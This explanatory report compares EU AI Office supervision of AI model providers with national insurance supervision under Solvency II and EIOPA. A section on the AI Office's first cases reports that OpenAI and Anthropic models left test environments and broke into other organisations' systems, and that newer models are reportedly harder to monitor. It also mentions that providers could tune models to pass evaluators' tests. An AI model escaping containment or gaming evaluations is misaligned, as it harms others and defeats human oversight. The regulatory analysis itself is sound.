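# Supervision of general-purpose AI by the EU AI Office compared with national insurance supervision coordinated by EIOPA

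## The companies, their risk reports and their supervisors

In the European Union (EU), a single body, the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels, supervises the makers of the most capable AI models. It applies the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, to any company that brings such a model to the European market. For insurance, each member state has its own authority, which licenses insurers and monitors their finances. An EU agency in Frankfurt, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), tries to keep supervision consistent across countries.

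The AI Office and national insurance supervisors both depend on reports in which companies assess their own risks and explain why they consider them tolerable. Once a company submits its report, the supervisor has to decide whether to believe it. Insurance supervisors have done this under common EU rules since 2016, while the AI Office has had the power to enforce the corresponding rules for AI models only since 2 August 2026.

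### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act's rules on models start with a broad class, general-purpose AI models. The legal definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, covers models that show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many other products. As a working rule, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Every provider must document its model and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

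Providers of a much smaller class of models have heavier duties. These are general-purpose models "with systemic risk", here called systemic-risk models, which are so capable that a failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce these risks.

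The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to enter the class of models with systemic risk. The model can have "high impact capabilities", assessed with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission can designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Because training compute is easier to measure than capability, the law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. This threshold is a proxy for the models the law is meant to cover. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and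 answers, describes these as the most advanced models at a given time, together with any of equivalent impact, and adds that a "handful of companies" then made them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, counted 33 publicly disclosed models above the compute threshold, made by twelve developers. Seven of the twelve are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI) and one is the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only Mistral AI, of Paris, is based in the EU. The count is rough because Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores when developers did not disclose it. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the group tested it, and 22 further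 models might also belong on the list. Some of the 33 may never have reached European customers. Still, no likely correction would make the developers mostly European. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, names two newer entrants, the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, among the companies under the AI Office's watch.

The field may not stay small. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and experts and governments had urged it to update the figure, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The size of the field matters because a single office is much easier to justify when it supervises ten companies than when it supervises fifty.

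### The model report

The AI Act obliges providers to assess systemic risks but leaves the method largely open. The Code of Practice supplies a method. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared this voluntary code with many other parties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers can show that they meet their legal duties by signing and following the code. Twenty-one companies have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance some other way.

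Signatories with a systemic-risk model must give the AI Office a safety and security model report ("model report"). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code, sets out what the report must contain. The provider must justify in detail why the risks from the model are acceptable, state the safety margins it has allowed, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The rest of the report supports this justification. It describes how the provider identified and estimated the risks, gives the results of its tests, and explains which safeguards it has built and where they fall short. The provider must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that an outsider can see what the model did and need not rely on a score.

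The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can accept a short delay if it has an interim version and believes the company is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company then sends an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. It sends one sooner if something has undermined the original reasoning, such as a serious incident or a change in what the model can do.

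Providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk in the safety and security framework, a document separate from the risk report, and must justify those criteria. The AI Office therefore compares a company's measurements of its own risk with a limit that the company proposed.

### Solvency II and the ORSA

Insurers work from a firmer standard than AI providers do. Solvency II, the EU directive that has governed insurers' finances since January 2016, sets rules on capital, internal governance, public disclosure and supervision. Its central figure, the solvency capital requirement, is the capital an insurer needs to absorb the losses of a year so bad that it should come only once in 200 years. Most insurers calculate this figure with a standard formula, while others use an internal model, their own mathematical model of their risks, which supervisors must first approve. The minority with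 internal models write more than half of all premiums in Europe (EIOPA, 2025).

A general formula for required capital may poorly capture the risks of an unusual insurer, such as one that covers only hailstorms over vineyards. Each insurer must therefore carry out an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), in which its management works out how much capital the business needs, not just the legal minimum, given its own risks, its appetite for risk and its plans. Management must also assess whether the insurer will meet the legal requirements continuously, and how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the official calculation. Insurers repeat the assessment regularly, and immediately after any significant change in their risks, and report the results to their supervisor.

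Like the model report, the ORSA is a reasoned assessment, in this case of the company. It does not set the capital requirement, and an insurer can write a bad one while meeting every quantitative requirement. But the supervisor can compare it with the capital requirement, a long record of claims and the ORSAs of many similar companies. The AI Office has far less to compare a model report with. There is no long statistical record for models that help people build weapons, and the law sets no maximum probability of disaster for providers.

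### One licence for the whole market

An insurer needs a licence from only one member state to sell across the EU, either through branches in other countries or directly from home, for instance online. The authority that granted the licence is the home supervisor, and it alone is responsible for supervising the insurer's financial health across the EU. An authority in another country where the insurer sells is a host supervisor. It can act on how the insurer treats local customers, but it depends largely on the home supervisor to check that the insurer can pay their claims.

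EIOPA puts cross-border business at 11% of all insurance premiums in the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and expects the share to grow as more insurance moves online. It also reports that the 20 largest insurance groups write nearly 60% of all premiums and do much of that business in several countries. The cross-border share is still only 11% because large groups mostly expand through subsidiaries. When a French group owns a German insurer, the German authority licenses that insurer, and its sales in Germany count as domestic. The market therefore consists of many local companies, a modest amount of cross-border business, and a few large groups that operate across Europe through nationally licensed insurers.

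### The supervisors

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models and require providers to change models or withdraw them from the market, and the Commission can fine providers. One of the office's six units, A3, deals with systemic-risk models. The office gets its authority, budget and leadership from the Commission, whose other departments negotiate trade agreements and promote European technology.

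The type of authority that supervises insurers varies by country. Germany's BaFin also oversees banks and securities markets. In France and Ireland, the supervisor is the central bank or a body attached to it, while Italy has a specialised insurance authority, IVASS. National supervisors grant licences, approve internal models, read ORSAs, inspect companies on site and, as a last resort, close them. When a group spans several countries, its supervisors meet in a college, a standing forum where they exchange information and take some decisions together. National authorities supervise more than two thousand insurers in total, though one in a small state may supervise only a few dozen.

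EIOPA directly supervises almost no insurers. Since 2011 it has written guidelines and draft technical rules, collected data, joined supervisory colleges and reviewed the work of national supervisors. Its aim is to get national authorities to apply the same rules in the same way, which officials call supervisory convergence. The heads of those authorities hold the votes on its decision-making body, the Board of Supervisors. EIOPA can investigate, recommend and mediate, but it told the Commission in 2025 that its instruments "lack enforceability" and depend on the willingness and capacity of home supervisors to act.

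### Why the structures differ

Insurance supervision is national partly because of its age. Germany founded an imperial office for insurance supervision in 1901, and other countries set up theirs in the same era or soon after. The first European insurance directives, in the 1970s, coordinated these existing authorities. The single licence, which followed in the 1990s, relied on trust between them.

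In response to the 2008 financial crisis, the European Commission asked a group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, to propose a better design for financial supervision. In its February 2009 report, the group criticised the uneven quality of national supervisors and their weak cooperation, but recommended leaving daily supervision with them because they are closest to the markets and companies they oversee. New European authorities would set common standards and settle disputes. The regulation that created EIOPA in 2010 adopted this plan and describes a network in which day-to-day supervision stays national.

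National supervisors' closeness to the market matters in insurance. Insurance contract law is still national, as are the tax rules, the courts and much of the social security system that determine what a life or health policy has to cover. Any guarantee scheme that pays a failed insurer's customers is also national, and some countries have none. A government whose own scheme or taxpayers may have to cover a failure has a reason to want its own supervisors overseeing the insurer. The EU treaties are also a legal obstacle to central supervision, because they allow member states to give the European Central Bank tasks in supervising banks but explicitly exclude insurers. These reasons for national supervision are strong for a local motor insurer but weaker for the 20 largest groups, whose risks no single national authority can see in full.

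AI models had no such history of national supervision. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, relied on national authorities and had no separate regime for general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and no member state had an AI model supervisor whose powers it might want to protect. Their stated reason for centralising supervision, in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is "to make best use of the centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level". But the Commission had set up the AI Office only in early 2024, a few months before the Act became law, and still had to hire the experts.

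The stronger reason, which the recital does not state, is where the providers are based. The Act applies to them wherever that is (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Supervision by the home country works when companies are based across the EU. For AI models, France would have supervised Mistral AI, and each American firm would have fallen to whichever country hosts its European headquarters. The EU has tried a similar system for data protection, with 27 national authorities sharing the work. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, blames fragmentation for slow enforcement there and considers avoiding it an advantage of the AI Act's design.

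The Act supports this reading, because legislators centralised its enforcement only where companies were few and foreign. National authorities remain responsible for most AI systems, the finished products that firms build for uses such as hiring or lending. Those products are numerous and local, as insurers are. Under the exception in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161*, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, to avoid two authorities having overlapping powers.

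### Four tests

That pattern explains the two designs but does not show that either works. The rest of the comparison judges them on four points. The first is expertise, meaning whether the supervisor's staff know enough to find the weak step in a report by specialists who know the product better than anyone. Capacity is a separate matter, because a few experts cannot read everything, and a correct objection is of little use if it arrives a year after the model or the policy has gone on sale.

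Supervision is consistent if companies with similar risks get similar treatment. With dozens of national authorities, there is an obvious danger that they will treat such companies differently. A single office can also be inconsistent if it is more lenient with signatories of the code than their reports justify, or if it changes its standards from one year to the next.

The last test is resistance to capture, which is a supervisor's drift towards serving the interests of the companies it supervises or of those who protect them. A national authority may hesitate to embarrass an insurer that employs thousands of people in the country's capital. The AI Office has hardly any leading European companies to protect, but most of the companies it supervises come from the United States and China, and the Commission, which employs its staff, also has to negotiate with both governments.

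## How the AI Office supervises a model provider

Supervision of an AI model can begin before the model has any customers. Suppose an American company is training a model that it plans to offer in the EU. Article 52 of the AI Act, in the official text that the European Commission published in July 2026, gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission once the model has high impact capabilities, or once the company knows that it will have them. Companies plan in advance how much computing power they will use, so they usually know well before training ends that a model will pass the compute threshold.

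In its notification, the company can argue that a particular feature of the model keeps it from posing a systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, but the company has to prove this. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, it rejects the argument and the heavier duties apply. If a company does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate a model that it discovers by other means. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as the model's capabilities and number of users. Six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new and objective reasons.

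A provider can also challenge a designation in the EU's General Court, which hears most cases against EU decisions before any appeal to the Court of Justice. The designation stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Zalando and Amazon both challenged the Commission's designation of their online shops under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on platforms. Both lost in the General Court more than two years after they sued.

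### Informal dialogue

The AI Office should normally have the model report by the time the model goes on sale, but it does not have to approve the report. The AI Act has no licensing step like the one for insurers, so a company can start selling the model while officials are still reading the report.

If the report leaves something unexplained, officials usually start by talking to the company. They have held these "technical compliance dialogues" since August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* presents them as the AI Office's preferred first step. The office planned to intensify them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

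Supervision through dialogue suits a field in which companies and officials are still working out what a good risk assessment looks like. But it is hard for anyone else to check, because a dialogue produces no decision that the provider could challenge in court or the public could read.

Companies that have signed the Code of Practice can expect an easier start. In guidelines quoted in the Future of Life Institute's overview of the enforcement rules, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and says it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions, as Christoph notes.

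### Who can start a case, and who decides it

The Commission has exclusive powers over general-purpose models and must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to *Article 88*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision. The office's officials investigate and draft decisions, and the Commission adopts the binding ones. The 27 commissioners generally delegate routine steps to one commissioner or a senior official and decide together on serious matters such as fines. The responsible commissioner is Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president in charge of technology. Member states have no vote on individual cases.

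Several outsiders can ask the Commission to act, and the scientific panel has the most direct route. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 members, at most three from any one country, serving renewable two-year terms. Most of them work at universities. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A simple majority of members must support the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, as the Future of Life Institute explains. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs, but it cannot open a case or compel a company to answer.

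Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain too, and the Commission opened a channel for them on 31 July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These companies receive technical documentation that the public does not, so they are well placed to notice when a provider has left something out. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work on AI products. None of these requests obliges the Commission to open proceedings.

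### Requests for information and tests of the model

The first formal step is normally a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask for the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can let its lawyers reply but remains responsible for what they write.

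EU courts generally hear challenges only to acts that bind the recipient. Article 91 obliges the provider to answer a request, which suggests that the provider could contest it in court, but the AI Act does not settle the point.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model. *Article 92* of the AI Act requires it to consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, but not to get the Board's consent. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, even if the company has answered every question.

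The value of such a test depends on how much access the evaluators have to the model. Through an ordinary customer interface, they see only the model's replies to their inputs. With the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, they can examine its internal workings or check how easily someone could remove its safeguards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays down the procedure, allows the European Commission to request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can request every level of access that the company's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it.

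The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' work. The provider could otherwise use the logs to learn which dangers the evaluators were looking for and adjust the model to pass those particular tests.

Independent experts can carry out an evaluation on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert has worked under contract for the provider, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object, but an objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria, so the provider cannot easily use objections to delay an evaluation.

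The AI Office has to ask a model provider for documents, because Articles 91 and 92 do not authorise officials to enter the provider's offices and look through its records. It therefore needs some idea of which documents exist before it can ask for the right ones.

### Measures, fines and the courts

Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it tell the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In the most serious cases, the Commission can tell the provider to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal is effective when the model runs only on the provider's servers, but if the provider has published the weights, everyone who downloaded them still has a copy.

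The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before demanding anything. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules. Commitments can put safeguards in place faster than a contested case would, but they leave the legal question open for the next company.

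In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The model must threaten serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must show an infringement at first sight. This provision is in the procedural regulation, which the Commission wrote, and not in the part of the AI Act that governs models. A provider forced to hold back a release could therefore argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators never granted.

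Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The Future of Life Institute lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. Article 101 applies the same ceiling to all four grounds, contrary to Christoph, who gives a ceiling of 1% for failures over information and access.

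The Commission can send requests and test models without opening proceedings, but it must open them to impose a fine. It must then send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the Commission's file only at that stage. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in full, while the company receives versions without other firms' secrets. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a general limit of ten years.

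Article 94 also gives model providers rights from an older EU regulation on product safety, according to the accompanying recital (Springlex, 2024, an unofficial copy of the Act). Authorities must give reasons for a measure and tell the provider how to contest it. Before taking the measure, they must give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

The same institution, the Commission, investigates a provider, accuses it and rules on the accusation. The EU courts are the main outside check. They can annul a Commission decision but usually cannot replace it with their own. For fines, they have full jurisdiction and can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

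### AI products under the 2026 Omnibus

The powers described so far concern models, but most people use a model through an AI system such as a chatbot. National authorities supervise most of these systems, and Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes the division of work between them and the Commission as a hybrid. Legislators changed this division in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the AI Omnibus package of amendments. The regulation gives the AI Office sole charge of two groups of systems.

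The original Act had already assigned the AI Office one of these groups, systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus extends it to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group, so a firm cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models, but German authorities still supervise a recruitment tool that a German start-up builds on an OpenAI model.

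This group has exceptions where a specialised authority already exists. The exceptions include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. For example, an insurer that built its own model and used it to price health policies would answer to its financial supervisor for that system.

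The AI Office's other new responsibility is for AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, regardless of who made the underlying model. These platforms and search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission under the DSA. The Commission already supervises how they handle risks such as illegal content, and legislators wanted it to apply the DSA and the AI Act coherently.

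The AI Office has some powers over these systems that it lacks over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a national judge's authorisation where national law requires it. The office can also impose daily penalty payments until a company complies. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office has four months to say whether it will act. The Court of Justice can review these decisions too.

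Officials can inspect the Dublin office of a company that offers a chatbot, but must send written questions about the model inside it. The AI Office's new remit will grow in December 2027, when the rules for high-risk systems start to apply. Until then, the office will mainly enforce transparency rules and bans on certain practices. Of its 140 staff, 40 are assigned to AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

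### The first requests

The AI Office's first major case arose before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies. Both had already briefed the Commission, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

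The office probably sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, which have to deal with the requests.

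Developers of the most advanced models received one set of questions about security, their use of independent evaluators and their monitoring of models after release. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to Virkkunen's remarks to the scientific panel, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

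Another set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal dialogues. These requests fit the AI Office's announced policy of using formal powers where dialogue had failed.

Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider must supply what the Commission asks for, so answering was probably mandatory despite the title.

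Central supervision helped at this stage. The AI Office put questions to dozens of companies around the world 22 days after its powers took effect. Nobody had to work out which member state was responsible for OpenAI, or persuade a national authority to take an interest in a company with few employees in its country.

### What the companies had not told the Commission

The next steps took longer. By mid-October, the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily insufficient and had sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and whether developers can still monitor them.

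Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further, specific questions the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's account, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, is more direct, but the two may describe different rounds of questions.

In November, more than three months after the companies' first disclosures, the Commission was still asking basic questions about the incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

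Virkkunen explained that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the reports did not give an overall picture. She said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own AI agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also knew of incidents at other companies.

Some of this gap would exist under any supervisor. A company cannot report an event it has not noticed, and an office in each member state would not have noticed it either. But apart from companies' reports, the AI Office has no regular source of facts about what happens inside a laboratory. According to Uuk, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make a similar criticism in an open letter. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims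 about computing power and test results.

Both companies replied to the Commission on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

### Models under test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out a similar exclusion in the provision on the Act's scope. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover testing. On this reading, a model that has never been placed on the market is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so its developer cannot break the rules for such models by losing control of it in a test.

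Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that a provider's duties begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, which may be months before release. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This duty would do little to reduce development risks if it began only on the day of release.

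The European Commission also pointed in 2024 to a recital on internal use. When a provider builds its model into its own AI system, the law can treat the model as being on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not if the model poses systemic risk. This gives the Commission only limited help, because the passage concerns models that a company has put to use and does not specifically address tests. Recitals also guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties themselves.

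Much depends on facts the Commission has been asking about. The exclusion protects only models that are not yet on the market, so it would not cover a model that customers were already using when the test went wrong. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have a stronger case arguing that the incident exposed a poor risk assessment of a model the company later sold than treating the break-in itself as the infringement. People familiar with the plans described a similar argument to Bloomberg, based on a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

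Timing could cause a further dispute. Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to impose fines only in August 2026. A provider could argue that it cannot be fined for conduct that had ended by July 2026. The Commission could reply that an inadequate risk assessment remains an infringement until the provider corrects it.

### The planned proceedings

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December and otherwise in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not opened proceedings, and the AI Office's only publicly known actions were those requests. Bloomberg also expected the cases to increase tension with the United States.

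Opening proceedings could lead to a decision subject to court review, though it would not itself settle the dispute over testing. The Commission opened its first DSA case, against the social network X, in December 2023, four months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms, and imposed a fine two years later. If the first case under the AI Act takes as long, few people will still use the models involved in the summer's incidents by the time the Commission decides, because AI developers now replace their leading models within months.

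## How national supervisors and colleges review an ORSA

An insurance supervisor usually already knows a company well when it reads one of its risk reports, because the company needed a licence to start. A hypothetical Italian company that insures vineyards against hail would have a licence from IVASS, the Italian supervisor, and would regularly send it capital figures. Suppose the company holds €60 million in capital, which is 150% of its solvency capital requirement of €40 million. In the ORSA, its board must explain whether that margin is adequate.

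### From the board to the supervisor

Under EIOPA's ORSA guidelines, which date from the start of Solvency II, directors should steer the assessment and challenge its results. In this case, the risk managers point out that hail destroys vines more easily than roofs, and that most of the insured vineyards lie in a few neighbouring valleys, so one storm could hit nearly all of them. They estimate that the company really needs €55 million.

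The board also plans to grow the business by 20% a year, which could lead to two shortfalls that the 150% ratio does not show. If the legal requirement grows at the same rate, it will reach €48 million after one year, €58 million after two and €69 million after three. Without new capital or retained profits, the company would fall short of the legal requirement in the third year. It would fall short of its own estimate within the first year, as that estimate rises from €55 million to €66 million.

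An insurer has two weeks after concluding its ORSA to send the report to its home supervisor. Each insurer chooses when in the year to do the assessment, so there is no common filing date. Most insurers already do one every year. Amended Solvency II rules will require this from 30 January 2027, but will let small and simple insurers do one every two years unless their risks change significantly in between.

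An ORSA does not require the supervisor's approval, so the insurer can keep selling policies while officials review it. An AI provider that has filed its model report can likewise keep selling its model during the review.

### What the supervisor checks

Article 36 of Solvency II requires supervisors to review an insurer's strategies, processes and reporting procedures, and to judge both the risks the insurer faces and its ability to assess them. EIOPA's *Guidelines on Supervisory Review Process* (2025), a draft revision of the guidance on Article 36, call for a review that is risk-based, forward-looking and proportionate. National supervisors work from largely the same texts. The Central Bank of Ireland, for instance, bases its governance checks on the directive, the Commission's more detailed regulation and EIOPA's guidelines, including those on the ORSA.

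An official at IVASS can start by checking the ORSA against the company's own records. The capital figures should agree with its regular returns, and the predicted losses should be broadly consistent with past claims. IVASS can also see what other insurers assume about hail in the same region. If the company expects half the losses that its competitors do, it will have to explain why.

The official then reviews the assumptions about the future. The official might ask where the extra capital would come from if two bad summers used up the profits, or whether the growth plan would still work if reinsurers, which insure the insurer, doubled their prices. In a good answer, the company names an action and shows that it could take it in time. For example, "we would raise capital" is a weak answer if the company has just lost a third of its capital to a storm.

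The board's role in the ORSA is harder to check from a document. Under EIOPA's guidelines, insurers should use the ORSA in their business planning, so an official can ask which decision it changed. Minutes showing that directors cut the growth target after seeing the €66 million figure would be good evidence that they used it. If the board approved the plan in March and first discussed the ORSA in June, the assessment probably didn't influence the plan.

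The company must also report how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the standard formula. It has a reason to understate a large departure, because reporting one shows the supervisor where its capital may be too low. The law weakens this incentive by keeping the ORSA separate from the capital requirement, so IVASS cannot demand €55 million just because the company reported that figure.

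To raise the legal requirement, IVASS would have to impose a capital add-on, which Solvency II reserves for exceptional circumstances. It would have to show that the company's risks differ significantly from the formula's assumptions. It would also normally have to show that requiring an internal model would be inappropriate or had already failed, though it can impose an add-on while the company develops one. These conditions make it safer for a company to be candid in its ORSA, but they also mean that a supervisor who is right about a risk may still need a long argument to require more capital for it.

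ORSAs can fall well short of supervisors' expectations on climate risk. EIOPA found in 2021 that only a small minority of insurers tested climate scenarios in their ORSAs, and that most assessments covered only a short period. From January 2027, insurers with material climate risks must examine at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with considerably more. The exemption for small and simple insurers could cover a company as exposed to the weather as the hail insurer.

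The written guidance for these checks may also shrink. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, reports that EIOPA consulted on deleting about 83 of 294 guidelines, including some on the ORSA. EIOPA argued that the revised rules make them redundant or that insurers already follow them. The cuts would give insurers less to read, but supervisors would have less shared guidance to cite when they reject an assessment.

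### Ratings, inspections and orders

Supervisors use the conclusions from the ORSA, along with the insurer's returns, earlier inspections and other information, to rate the insurer. The rating combines the damage that the insurer's failure would cause with the likelihood of serious trouble. BaFin, for example, places insurers in a grid according to their importance to the market and a quality grade from A to D. It uses an insurer's place in the grid to help decide how closely to monitor it.

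IVASS would probably class the hail insurer as unimportant to the national market and would normally give it little attention. But if the insurer's ORSA showed fast growth in a few valleys, IVASS would have a reason to bring forward an inspection of how the company accepts new business and buys reinsurance.

In February, EIOPA (2026) published its final revised guidelines on supervisory review, which apply from 30 January 2027. According to the summary in the Solvency II Association's *Solvency 2 News, March 2026* (2026), the guidelines give supervisors more detail on risk classification and on the supervisory plan, which sets how intensively an insurer is supervised. The plan must include a minimum level of engagement. This matters most for small companies, whose reports could go unread for years under a purely risk-based system.

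During an inspection, officials can examine the calculations behind the ORSA, read board papers and question the staff who chose the assumptions, whereas the AI Office has no such power over models.

If IVASS finds the ORSA weak, it can write to the board, call in the directors, or require the company to fix its risk management and repeat the assessment. The capital add-on is a more severe measure. The consequences of breaching the capital requirement are fixed. The insurer must submit a recovery plan within two months and normally restore its capital within six. If it falls below a second, lower minimum and cannot recover quickly, it loses its licence. The revised guidelines also cover intervention when an insurer still meets the requirement but may soon breach it.

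Insurers publish a yearly solvency report, but the ORSA and the supervisor's comments on it are confidential. Outsiders can study the review procedure in detail but can rarely judge how well a supervisor handled a particular ORSA.

### The group supervisor and the group ORSA

Suppose the hail insurer belongs to a German insurer that also owns a life insurer in Ireland and sells home insurance in Portugal through a branch. The Italian and Irish subsidiaries have their own licences, boards and capital requirements, but the Portuguese branch does not, because it is legally part of the German company.

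BaFin is the group supervisor, since it licensed the insurer at the top. When the parent is a holding company that sells no insurance itself, the role sometimes goes to the authority that licensed the insurer with the largest balance sheet, under Article 247 of Solvency II as EIOPA reproduces it. The supervisors can jointly choose someone else if the normal rule would be inappropriate for the group's structure. They have three months to agree. Any of them can refer a dispute to EIOPA in that time, and EIOPA then has one month to decide.

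The German parent must carry out an ORSA for the whole group, and BaFin reviews it. This ORSA has to go beyond the subsidiaries' reports to cover risks that arise from belonging to a group, such as loans between its companies or several companies relying on the same reinsurer.

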